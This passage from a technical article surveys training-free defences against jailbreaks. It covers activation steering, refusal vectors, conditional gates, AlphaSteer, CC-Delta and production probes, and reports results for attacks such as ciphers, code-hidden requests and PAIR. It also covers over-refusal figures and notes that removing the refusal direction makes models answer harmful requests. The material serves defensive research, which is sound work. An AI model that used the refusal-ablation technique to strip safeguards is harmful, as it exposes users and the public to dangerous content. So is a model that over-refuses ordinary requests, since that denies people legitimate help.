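and the risk score is the distance to the harmless group minus the distance to the harmful one. If the harmless group has average 0 and spread 1, and the harmful group average 4 and spread 2, a value of 3 gives 9 − 0.25 = 8.75. The score is well above zero, so the activation fits the harmful group much better. The actual method makes the same comparison with many numbers at once.

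Scores for single tokens are noisy, so TrajGuard averages the score over the last eight tokens and the eight layers, then blends the result with the previous value. When the blended score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the answer and sends the request and the partial answer to a judge, which by default is the same model with a different prompt. If the judge classifies the exchange as unsafe, TrajGuard ends the answer. Otherwise, it resets the score and the model continues.

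Liu and colleagues report these results for Vicuna 7B, with refusals measured on XSTest:

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless questions refused | Added time per token | What has to be trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 37.0% | None | Nothing |
| Goal Prioritization (an instruction) | 23% | 57.4% | Under 0.1 ms | Nothing |
| Self-Guard (the model reviews its own answers) | 15% | 51.8% | 24.6 ms | The main model |
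| Llama Guard 3 | 24% | 45.4% | 38.5 ms | A safety classifier |
| Qwen3Guard | 8% | 49.4% | 42.8 ms | A safety classifier |
| TrajGuard | 5% | 38.5% | 5.2 ms | Nothing, but it needs labelled instructions |

TrajGuard had the best results on attack success and on refusals, but the comparison favored it because the two safety classifiers screened only the request, while TrajGuard's judge also checks part of the answer. A classifier that also checked answers would probably have caught more attacks but added more delay.

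The judge keeps the system from refusing many legitimate users. Without it, false refusals rose by 18.4 percentage points. The activation score determines when the system calls the judge, which mainly saves time. Calling the judge every 40 tokens instead added 750 milliseconds per answer, compared with 190 for the full system.

TrajGuard's harmful group contains plain harmful instructions and no jailbreaks, so a provider that has already set it up may be able to stop a new technique before anyone reports it. Setting it up for the first time takes longer, because it requires 18,000 labelled instructions and a threshold chosen for each model. The researchers expect it to need recalibration for specialised fields such as medicine or law. They also warn that an attacker with full access to the model and the defence could learn to keep the activations away from the harmful region.

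TrajGuard also takes time to react, stepping in after 18 to 33 tokens for most types of attack but after 86 on average for nested fiction. A service that displays text as the model writes it would have shown the user several lines by then, so the provider would have to delay the display or accept that users will see the start of a harmful answer.

### A learned prefix

Arif and colleagues propose safety policy patching, which resembles an added instruction but requires gradients. The patch is a set of 50 "virtual tokens", lists of numbers that the system places before the user's text. They have the same form as the lists for real tokens but needn't correspond to words. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the patch contains 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, about 0.003% of the model's size. At two bytes each, they fit in less than half a megabyte, so a vendor could send the patch to customers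 who run the model themselves. To remove the patch, the customer stops adding it to the input.

Training has two stages and requires a safer model to imitate. The researchers first adjust the prefix until the original model, with its weights frozen, tends to reproduce the safer model's answers. They then use pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, to adjust the prefix so that the safer answer becomes more likely relative to the other. They discard pairs in which the difference in safety is small or the better answer is still unsafe. The first stage alone gave fluent text but limited gains in safety, and the second alone improved safety but made the writing worse.

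With both stages, the patch substantially reduced toxic text, while the plain written instruction had barely helped. On gender bias, it came close to the specially trained model it was imitating. Arif and colleagues report safety gains comparable to those from LoRA adapters, a common form of fine-tuning that here required training about 200 times as many parameters.

The patch is limited as an emergency measure because it needs a safer model whose answers it can copy. If a new jailbreak works on every model available to the provider, someone must first write good answers or select them from many attempts. But training can start from the numbers that represent an ordinary written instruction. A provider could therefore add that instruction to the system prompt on the day the jailbreak is reported and later train a patch starting from the same wording.

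## Building a steering vector from a few examples

When an added instruction doesn't stop an attack, a provider that runs the model itself can try a steering vector. Computing the vector takes less time than collecting suitable examples and testing where and how strongly to apply it.

### Collecting pairs and subtracting averages

The provider needs two sets of prompts that differ, as far as possible, only in what it wants to change. For the museum, one pair might be a plain question about where the bronze owl is, which the assistant refuses to answer, and the same question inside the story trick, which it answers. Both prompts should include the museum's system prompt, since the assistant has no other reason to refuse.

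Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, built vectors from pairs of this kind. They combined 352 harmful requests with 25 types of jailbreak and computed a separate vector for each type that worked well. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, contrasted 128 harmful requests with 128 harmless ones. A provider can prepare a vector from harmful and harmless requests before anyone reports an attack. Building one from jailbreak pairs requires a working jailbreak, but the resulting vector measures what the jailbreak changed.

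The provider then runs every prompt through the model and records the activations. One run produces the activations at all layers, so recording many layers takes little more compute than recording one. The choice of token matters because only the activations at late tokens can reflect the whole request. Ball and colleagues used the last token of the instruction. Arditi and colleagues tried each of the tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's message and the model's answer.

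Finally, the provider averages each set and subtracts:

v = (average activation when the model refuses) − (average activation when the jailbreak works)

The steering vector v is the difference in means between the jailbreaks and the plain requests. Subtraction cancels features such as topic and length only if the two sets share them. If all the jailbreaks concerned chemistry and all the plain requests concerned burglary, v would partly be a direction from chemistry to burglary.

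Without a matching set, a provider can subtract the average activation over its whole dataset from the average over the examples that show the behaviour, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. If half the dataset shows the behaviour, the result points the same way as the ordinary difference but is half as long. The two groups may still differ in topic.

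### A worked example

Suppose activations have three numbers. Plain harmful requests, which the model refuses, average (2, 1, 0). The same requests in jailbreak form average (0.5, 1, 1). Then

v = (2, 1, 0) − (0.5, 1, 1) = (1.5, 0, −1)

The length of v is √(1.5² + 0² + 1²) = √3.25, or about 1.80. Dividing v by its length gives the unit vector u = (0.83, 0, −0.55), which has the same direction and a length of 1. The projection of an activation h onto u is the dot product h · u, which measures how far h lies along that direction. The refused group's average has a projection of 3/1.80, or about 1.66.

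A new jailbreak produces the activation (0.4, 1.2, 1.1). Its projection is (0.4 × 1.5 − 1.1)/1.80, or about −0.28. To move it to the refused group's average projection, we add 1.66 + 0.28 = 1.94 times u. The result is about (2.02, 1.2, 0.02), close to the refused average. The middle number stays at 1.2 because the two groups did not differ there.

Now suppose a harmless request has the activation (0.3, 2, 0.8). Its middle number sets it apart from both groups, but that number doesn't affect its projection onto v. The same push of 1.94 moves the projection from −0.19 to 1.75, slightly past the refused average, so the model will probably refuse the request. Calculating a separate push for each request would hardly help, since this one would still get a push of about 1.86. Avoiding the refusal requires a gate that classifies the request as harmless and leaves its activation unchanged.

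### Choosing the layer and strength

Arditi and colleagues computed a vector for every combination of layer and token position. With 32 layers and five positions, that would give 160 candidates. They compared the candidates on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests left out of the averages. A good candidate made the model refuse when they added it, stopped refusals when they removed it, and had little other effect on the model.

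The best layer and token position differ between models. Cheng and colleagues found their best refusal vector at layer 15 and the last prompt token in Gemma 2 2B, but at layer 20 and eight tokens from the end in Qwen 3 8B. Applying the vector at several layers without testing them is also risky. On an 8B Llama model, *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that steering at early layers did almost nothing, steering at layer 15 improved results, and steering at some other layers made them worse than no steering.

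*TopoSteer* proposes ranking layers without test runs, using a geometric measure of how the differences for individual pairs are spread out. This could shorten an emergency search, but the ranking should only be used to make a shortlist, because *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that how well a vector separates its two groups of examples is a poor guide to how well steering works. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) avoids having to choose a layer by steering at every layer and learning how strongly to steer, which requires training a gate.

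Strength has no standard scale. In the worked example, the same push takes α = 1.08 with v and α = 1.94 with u. In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B still wrote coherent text at strengths from −0.6 to 0.6, and Gemma 2 9B from −12 to 16. A strength copied from one model to another could have no effect or turn every answer into nonsense.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests a search in two steps. The provider first finds the largest strength at which the model still works properly, for example without repeating a few tokens or ignoring the prompt. Below that ceiling, it picks the strength with the greatest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a fixed budget. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses a related rule:

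α* = the largest α for which D(P, P_α) ≤ ε

P and P_α are the probabilities of the next token without and with steering, D measures how far apart they are (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and ε is the limit. For a jailbreak defence, it makes sense to apply this limit only to harmless requests, because on a jailbreak the provider wants a large change in the next token, from "Sure" to "Sorry".

Once the tests are done, the provider should freeze the vector and store it with everything needed to use it correctly, including the exact model version, layer, token positions, strength, chat format, system prompt, example prompts and test results. The record should also say which average was subtracted from which, because conventions differ and an engineer who mixed them up would make the model easier to jailbreak. *Always Refuse* (Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) defines its refusal vector as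 the average for safe prompts minus the average for unsafe ones, the reverse of the order in Arditi and colleagues' work.

### Why refusal suits this method

Safety training has already taught the model to refuse, so the vector only has to trigger that behaviour. It doesn't have to supply any content, because refusals are much the same whatever the request.

Arditi and colleagues tested this in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the vector at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. To test the reverse, they removed the direction at every layer:

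h' = h − (h · u)u

This subtracts the activation's whole projection on u. For (2.02, 1.2, 0.02), it would cancel the push and reduce the projection to zero. With the direction removed, the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused.

Refusal depends on more than this one direction. Arditi and colleagues also removed the direction by editing the model's weights. On one benchmark, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 80% of harmful requests without a system prompt but only 23% with the default one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them distinct. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over unclear questions or missing abilities. Yet steering with any of them led to the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusal, so a provider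 can't avoid over-refusal by choosing a different refusal direction.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. On that account, a jailbreak can suppress the refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful, and steering would restore the refusal. But Ball and colleagues found that effective jailbreaks also weakened the harmfulness signal in most of their models, so a defence that relies on that signal could miss some attacks.

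Cheng and colleagues traced how the vector's effect spreads through three small models and found that about 10% of the connections between components were enough to reproduce 85% of it. For two of the models, they also trained vectors by two other methods. These pointed in rather different directions from the averaged vector, but more than 90% of the connections they relied on were the same. This suggests that simple subtraction can reach much the same mechanism as training, although the trained vectors may still use it better. Setting 85% to 96% of the numbers in each vector to zero also preserved most of the effect. The study covered only refusal, so other behaviours may be less concentrated.

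### Refusal Activation Steering and Jailbreak Antidote

Refusal Activation Steering, by Borah and colleagues, follows the basic recipe but uses many more examples, about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts. It reads activations at the first token of the answer and adds the vector only while the model writes the answer's first few tokens. The researchers chose layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B because it best separated the safe prompts from the unsafe ones.

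They tested it on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks. The vector lowered attack success from 52% to 31%, while a system prompt asking the model to act responsibly lowered it only to 47%. Refusals of the harmless prompts rose from 5.2% to 7.1%, a difference of only four prompts, which is too few to show how often ordinary users would notice the change. The vector worked best when the harmful intent was explicit. It often failed on technical requests with a plausible innocent use, such as those about chemical mixtures or software exploits. The disputed requests in the Fable 5 case were of this kind, so it is doubtful that a plain refusal vector would have helped there.

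Shen and colleagues' Jailbreak Antidote uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. The activations came from harmful and harmless prompts, without any jailbreaks. The direction is useful for safety only if harmfulness is the largest difference among the activations, so the prompts need to be alike in other respects. The method then keeps the largest 5% of the numbers in the direction and sets the rest to zero. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, it would edit about 205 at each chosen layer. Editing 5% of the numbers protected the model about as well as editing all of them, and the full edit made ordinary answers much worse.

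Shen and colleagues tested nine models against ten types of attack and unaltered harmful requests. Average attack success fell from 39% to zero on Llama 3 70B and from 31% to under 1% on Llama 3 8B. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell only from 37% to 22%. A slower defence that combines the answers to several rewordings of each prompt did better on that model. Answers to ordinary requests stayed about as good as before in all nine models. The judge counted an attack as successful only if the answer scored ten out of ten for harmfulness, so some of the attacks counted as blocked may have produced partly harmful answers.

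The researchers also let three automated attacks adapt to the steered model while the defence stayed fixed. On Llama 3 8B, steering reduced the success rate of the most successful attack from 27% to 7%. On the older Llama 2 7B, it reduced the same attack's success rate from 54% to 17%.

### Sparse autoencoders and CC-Delta

Each number in an activation usually contributes to many concepts at once, so a push meant to cause refusal can also disturb grammar or arithmetic. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It is a small network that turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any one token, and then reconstructs the activation from that list:

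z = σ(W₁h + b₁)  and  ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here z is the list of features and ĥ is the reconstruction. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ come from training, and σ sets most features to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B that expands 4,096 numbers into about 131,000 features.

Their method, CC-Delta, uses pairs in which the jailbreak contains the harmful request word for word. It compares only the words of the request, once on their own and once inside the jailbreak, so differences in the surrounding text don't enter the average directly. For each feature, it then does the following:

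1. It averages the feature over the words of the request in both versions and subtracts one average from the other.
2. It discards the feature if it changes in more than 95% of pairs, since such a change probably reflects the jailbreak's format.
3. It keeps the feature only if a statistical test shows a consistent shift in one direction.
4. It ranks the remaining features by the size of their typical shift relative to its variability, and selects those at the top.

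During an answer, CC-Delta moves the selected features back towards their values for the plain request. Because the reconstruction step is linear, a fixed change to the features always produces the same change in the activation:

v = αW₂(m ⊙ Δ)

Δ is the list of average shifts, m contains a 1 for each selected feature and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The provider can calculate v once, discard the autoencoder and add v like any other steering vector. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the added time per token from 2.2 milliseconds to less than 0.1.

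Assogba and colleagues used 2,020 pairs from five types of attack to select features for four models. They then tested steering with those features on twelve fixed types of attack, including seven not used in the selection. They also tested it on PAIR, an adaptive attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's answers. The table gives their safety score, which is 100 when no answer is harmful. For the fixed attacks, they allowed steering to lower scores for knowledge, instruction following and fluency by at most 10 points each. The PAIR results in the table use a looser limit of 25 points.

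| Model | Fixed: no defence | Fixed: written reminder | Fixed: averaged vector | Fixed: CC-Delta | PAIR: no defence | PAIR: averaged vector | PAIR: CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54 | 60 | 60 | 63 | 22 | 48 | 68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56 | 64 | 70 | 71 | 19 | 22 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 | 77 | 67 | 74 | 17 | 18 | 67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53 | 64 | 57 | 70 | 17 | 28 | 63 |

CC-Delta beat the averaged vector throughout, although only narrowly on Gemma 2 9B against the fixed attacks. The written reminder, a few sentences asking the model to behave responsibly, did better than CC-Delta on Llama and came fairly close to it on the smaller Gemma, with almost no loss of quality. OpenAI's Moderation API, an external filter, scored between 79 and 84 against the fixed attacks when it screened requests. This was higher than any score in the table, but the researchers did not count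 any harmless requests it might block.

Against PAIR, the same filter reached at most 43, so CC-Delta had a clear advantage on three of the four models. Average quality fell there too, by about 10 to 13 points on those three. With no limit on quality loss, CC-Delta scored about 99 against the fixed attacks on every model, but the text it produced was barely readable or worse.

CC-Delta is training-free only for a provider that already has an autoencoder for the right model and layer, because training one requires gradients and a large collection of activations. Assogba and colleagues used public autoencoders, which for Qwen covered only one layer. An existing autoencoder may also lack the necessary features. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a post about steering research, cites a case in which autoencoders trained on pretraining text failed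 to capture the chat model's refusal direction.

Even when the method works, the features are hard to interpret. The highest-ranked one for Llama responds to text about legal limits on free speech, which seems relevant, but the third responds to musicians. Inside a jailbreak, all of the top 25 were weaker than in the plain request, and most were inactive. The attacks therefore seem to work largely by switching off something that the plain request switches on, which may be why pushing activations back towards the plain request helps.

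### How many examples are enough

Averaging over more pairs reduces the error from random differences between prompts, but halving that error takes four times as many pairs. *VSPO* (2026) steered a model towards expert-sounding answers, and quality rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs, then levelled off. A larger model wrote the pairs, so a provider need not collect them all from real users.

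Other behaviours may need more examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from small samples with vectors from 500 pairs on 36 datasets. How quickly the small-sample vectors approached the full ones clearly varied between datasets, and the study used 250 pairs by default. A provider can check its own examples in minutes by computing a vector from each half of them. If the two vectors point in different directions, it needs more pairs.

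More pairs also make stronger steering possible. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths. Vectors from larger datasets kept improving as the strength rose, and damaged the text only at higher strengths. Adding examples helped more than choosing more extreme ones.

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors trained on one prompt each. The best of 24 such vectors for Gemma 2 2B made the model comply with 97% of harmful test requests, but only three exceeded 70%. These vectors suppressed refusal rather than strengthening it, and finding them required gradients, so they are weak evidence about a training-free defence built from one report. With only one reported jailbreak, it is probably better to have a language model write variants of it, as Peng and colleagues did for classifiers.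 However, even a hundred variants of one jailbreak share its peculiarities, and a vector that averages them will too.

### Attacks the vector has not seen

Vectors often work on attacks that look quite different from the examples used to build them. Ball and colleagues built a vector from each type of jailbreak and tested it on successful jailbreaks of every other type. For three of their four models, average attack success fell from 100% to less than 14%, whichever vector they used. On the fourth, Qwen 1.5 14B, it fell to below 1%. Even a vector from attacks that append meaningless strings of characters stopped attacks written in ordinary language.

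They also tried a random vector of the same length, which reduced attack success to between 57% and 71%. Part of the effect of any steering vector may therefore come from disrupting the model, so a provider should include a random vector in its own tests. The random vector sometimes produced broken text, whereas the jailbreak vectors mostly produced clear refusals. Similar transfer seems possible in models that read both text and images. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), a direction from 50 successful jailbreaks and 50 refusals in one category of harm substantially reduced attack success in four others on such a model.

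Fixed vectors have the most trouble with encoded requests, and Ball and colleagues left out two common encodings. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several steering methods on seven types of attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, Jailbreak Antidote, a fixed-vector method, blocked at least 86% of attacks in each of five types, but 63% of those that hid the request in code and none of those written in a cipher. Another fixed-vector method blocked 67% of the code attacks and 61% of the cipher attacks. According to Weng and colleagues, such vectors come mainly from refusals of plain-text requests, and requests in code or cipher look different inside the model.

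Stronger steering can overcome this, but it can also make the model answer fewer harmless questions. BiPO, a method in the comparison that trains a single fixed vector, blocked every enciphered attack but reduced the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama answered from 93% to 8%.

FineSteer instead builds a different vector for each request. It groups the differences between good and bad answers into clusters, uses the centre of each cluster as a basic vector, and trains a small network to mix and adjust these vectors. A gate controls whether the resulting vector is applied. FineSteer blocked 93% of the enciphered attacks on Llama and 99% of the code-based ones, and the model still answered 91% of the harmless questions. The network needs training, but this took less than two minutes on an eight-billion-parameter model. Weng and colleagues tested only models with three to nine billion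 parameters.

They also replaced the tailored vectors with a single fixed one and kept the gate. On Qwen 2.5 7B, this version blocked 88% of the code-based attacks, compared with 97% for the full method and 4% for the undefended model. It solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems, close to the undefended model's 97%. When they kept the tailored vectors and removed the gate, the model solved only 34% of the problems. A provider that needs to respond quickly may therefore benefit more from building a good gate than from improving the vector.

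## Applying steering only to suspect requests

Constant steering applies the same vector to every request, so it blocks ordinary questions along with attacks. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested one such vector on three open models. It stopped almost all jailbreaks of seven types, but Llama 3.1 8B then answered only 4% of the harmless XSTest questions, down from 92%, and Qwen 2.5 7B solved 1% of a set of school mathematics problems, down from 96%.

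A gate confines this damage to the requests that trigger it. If the gate fires on a share q of harmless requests, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses is

refused = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀

where r₁ is the refusal rate with steering and r₀ the rate without it. Suppose r₁ is 95% and r₀ is 1%. A gate that fires on 2% of harmless requests brings the total to about 2.9%, compared with 95% for constant steering. In exchange, an attack that doesn't trigger the gate meets no steering at all.

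### Conditional activation steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built a gate from a second vector. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector for refusal. The condition vector c represents a kind of request, such as harmful ones, and serves only to test whether a new request is of that kind:

h' = h + g(s) αv, where s = sim(h, proj_c h)

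Here proj_c h is the part of the activation h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity. The gate g(s) is 1 if the score s falls on the chosen side of a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The method works as follows:

1. The provider collects harmful and harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues had a language model write 4,050 harmful ones in 45 categories and paired each with a random harmless instruction.
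2. It averages the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and uses principal component analysis to find the direction that best separates the two groups. This gives one condition vector per layer.
3. It tries many combinations of layer and threshold on the same prompts and keeps the one with the best balance between missed harmful requests and false alarms. A high score can indicate either group, depending on the layer, so the search also settles whether to steer above or below the threshold.
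4. When a user sends a request, the software computes s once, while the model reads the prompt.
5. If s meets the condition, the software adds the behaviour vector at its own chosen layers for every token of the answer. If not, the model runs unchanged.

The three-number example from the previous section shows how this helps. There, a jailbreak had the activation (0.4, 1.2, 1.1) and a harmless request (0.3, 2, 0.8), and the refusal vector affected both because it ignored the middle number. Let c be (0, 1, 0). The jailbreak then scores 1.2/1.68, or about 0.72, and the harmless request 2/2.17, or about 0.92. A rule that steers below 0.8 pushes the jailbreak towards refusal and leaves the other request alone. (Lee and colleagues also squash the projection with a tanh function, which the example leaves out.)

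Thresholds vary a lot between models. On Hermes 2 Pro, a variant of Llama 3, the best rule was to steer when the score at layer 7 fell below 0.048. On Zephyr, a variant of Mistral, useful thresholds for harmfulness lay between 0.4 and 0.6. Searching for them takes most of the setup time, but Lee and colleagues could reproduce most of their experiments within an hour. Neither the search nor the principal component analysis computes gradients, so the method requires no training.

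They tested it on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of each that the models refused.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: constant steering | Harmful: gated | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: constant steering | Harmless: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
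| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

Gating kept most of the gain on harmful prompts and removed nearly all the extra refusals. Working backwards through the formula above suggests that the gates fired on roughly 0.3% to 7% of the harmless prompts.

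This test was easy because the harmful prompts were plain requests without any jailbreak, and the harmless ones came from the same general collection of instructions that the researchers had used to build the gate. In a later comparison, Sheng and colleagues found that three newer models with conditional steering solved none of the mathematics problems, which they attribute to the gate misclassifying mathematics as malicious requests. The harmless examples for their own method included 900 mathematics problems, so the result partly reflects the choice of examples rather than the difference between methods. A provider should therefore build its gate from examples of everything its users do, including uncommon tasks.

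A provider can also combine conditions, for example by steering if a request resembles either hate speech or a legal question. It can also make the model refuse everything except one topic, by steering toward refusal when a request does not resemble that topic. This worked better for topics that differ more from the others, so confining a model to hate speech was easier than confining it to legal questions.

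### AdaSteer: adjusting the strength

Conditional steering is either on or off, but some attacks need a stronger push than others. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, found that the further a jailbreak's activation lies from the refusal side, the more steering the model needs before it refuses, and that the relation is close to a straight line. Harmless requests can lie just as far from the refusal side, however, so this measurement alone would give them a strong push too. AdaSteer therefore takes a second measurement and adds a second vector that pushes towards answering:

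h' = h + λᵣvᵣ + λ꜀v꜀

Both strengths depend on the request. Let μ be the average activation for harmful requests that the model answers. The direction dᵣ runs from μ to the average for harmful requests that it refuses, and d꜀ runs from μ to the average for harmless requests that it answers. Then

λᵣ = wᵣ (h − μ) · dᵣ + bᵣ  and  λ꜀ = w꜀ (h − μ) · d꜀ + b꜀

On Llama 3.1 8B, AdaSteer gave one type of automatically generated jailbreak an average λᵣ of 0.22 and λ꜀ of 0.03. Harmless XSTest questions averaged 0.08 and 0.32, so the push towards answering largely offset the push towards refusal. The refusal vector vᵣ is dᵣ, and the paper's formula for v꜀ projects d꜀ onto dᵣ. Both vectors therefore lie on the same line, and AdaSteer in effect makes one push whose size and sign depend on two measurements.

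The directions are differences between averages and need no fitting. To fit wᵣ and bᵣ, Zhao and colleagues steered harmful requests at increasing strengths and recorded the strength that produced a refusal. They fitted w꜀ and b꜀ in a similar way, using harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, then adjusted the numbers with a small search that used some jailbreaks. They call the fit logistic regression, which software usually solves with gradients, but the formula they print is a straight line, which can be fitted exactly without gradients. Neither method passes gradients through the language model.

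AdaSteer raised the share of attacks blocked from 41% to 92% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 30% to 86% for Gemma 2 9B, across seven types of attack. On two sets of harmless but suspicious-looking questions, the average share that Qwen answered fell from 95% to 91%, while Gemma's rose from 86% to 93%. Without the second vector, Qwen blocked slightly more attacks but answered only 80% of the harmless questions.

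Conditional steering did badly in the same comparison. It blocked 34% of attacks on Gemma and 42% on Qwen, hardly more than Qwen blocked with no defence. Zhao and colleagues argue that its gate separates plain harmful requests from harmless ones but fails on jailbreaks, which imitate harmless requests. Yet Sheng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AdaSteer, measured 67% on Qwen and 73% on Gemma for conditional steering. Their attack prompts were probably different, since undefended Qwen blocked only 21% of them. Even so, the gap is large enough that a published figure isn't a reliable guide to how well a provider's own gate will work.

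### AlphaSteer: using directions that harmless requests leave free

AlphaSteer has no threshold. It multiplies the activation by a matrix Δ to produce a different steering vector for each request:

h' = h + λΔh, where Δ = MP

Δh should be close to zero when the request is harmless and close to the refusal vector r when it is malicious. The matrix P keeps Δh small for harmless requests. To build it, Sheng and colleagues ran about 14,000 harmless prompts through the model, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and ranked the directions in activation space by how much these activations used them. P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along the least-used directions, typically the least-used 60%. Harmless activations have little in those directions, so P reduces them to almost zero.

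The matrix M then turns what survives of a malicious activation into r. Sheng and colleagues chose it with 2,000 malicious prompts by minimising

‖MPHₘ − R‖² + a‖MP‖²

where the columns of Hₘ are the malicious activations, every column of R is r, and a is a penalty that keeps the matrix from fitting the examples too closely.

Suppose each activation has three numbers, and the third is always zero for harmless activations. P then sets the first two to zero and keeps the third. If the third number is typically 2 for malicious activations, M can multiply it by r/2. Steering then adds r to a malicious activation (1, 1, 2), nothing to a harmless one (3, 1, 0), and r/20 to the activation of a slightly unusual harmless request (3, 1, 0.1).

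This minimisation has an exact solution that can be computed with ordinary matrix operations and no gradients, so AlphaSteer is training-free by the definition used here, although Sheng and colleagues describe Δ as learned. Fitting it for Llama 3.1 8B took 90 seconds, and it blocked over 90% of attacks. Fine-tuning the model to refuse the same malicious prompts took 20 minutes and blocked 69%. The matrix is much larger than a vector, with 16.8 million numbers for each steered layer in a model that has 4,096 numbers per activation.

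AlphaSteer raised the share of attacks blocked from 21% to 97% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 25% to 98% on Gemma 2 9B. None of the tested attack types had appeared in the fitting data. The share of harmless XSTest questions answered fell from 97% to 96% for Qwen and from 82% to 79% for Gemma. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems hardly changed. Sheng and colleagues did not test models above nine billion parameters or models that reason at length before answering.

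*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) returns to a simpler gate, one number per token that scales the steering there. In its tests on three models, this preserved more accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than AlphaSteer did for a similar steering effect. Engineers can also see which tokens triggered the steering, which is difficult with AlphaSteer's matrix. This would help them trace false alarms.

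### Why most flagged requests are harmless

These tests use roughly as many attacks as harmless requests, whereas on a real service attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a gate detects 95% of attacks and fires on 1% of legitimate requests. Among a million requests, 100 are attacks and the gate flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. The share of flagged requests that are attacks is

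95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

The gate flags about 105 legitimate requests for each attack it catches. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of flagged requests that are attacks to only 0.99%, so reducing false alarms would help far more than catching more attacks. For half of the flagged requests to be attacks, the gate could flag only about one in 10,500 legitimate requests.

The provider should therefore design its response for a user who is almost certainly legitimate. A vector strong enough to force a refusal is hard to justify at these rates unless a single successful attack could do great harm. Better options are to steer the model towards an answer that leaves out the riskiest details, ask the user what the request is for, or pass the request to a slower, more accurate check. If a second check caught 95% of the flagged attacks and wrongly stopped 1% of the flagged legitimate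 requests, the system would block about 90 attacks and 100 legitimate requests per million. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both may well misclassify the same requests.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. A gate that fires on 1% of all legitimate requests may never affect most users but interrupt a security engineer several times a day.

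### Reading activations in production

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ system checks exchanges in two stages. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, screens all traffic. Any exchange it flags goes to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier and makes the final decision. Because a flag from the first probe leads only to another check, Anthropic can let that probe raise more false alarms than users would tolerate as refusals.

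Over one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, a rate 87% lower than that of the first version of the classifiers. Anthropic estimates that the new system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first version. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak (a single strategy that works across many requests). If one request in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught 95% of attacks, at this false refusal rate it would still refuse about five harmless requests for each attack it blocked.

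Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini show how much the false-alarm rate depends on who is asking. Kramár and colleagues compared their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a classifier for requests to help with cyberattacks:

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
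| Plain attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

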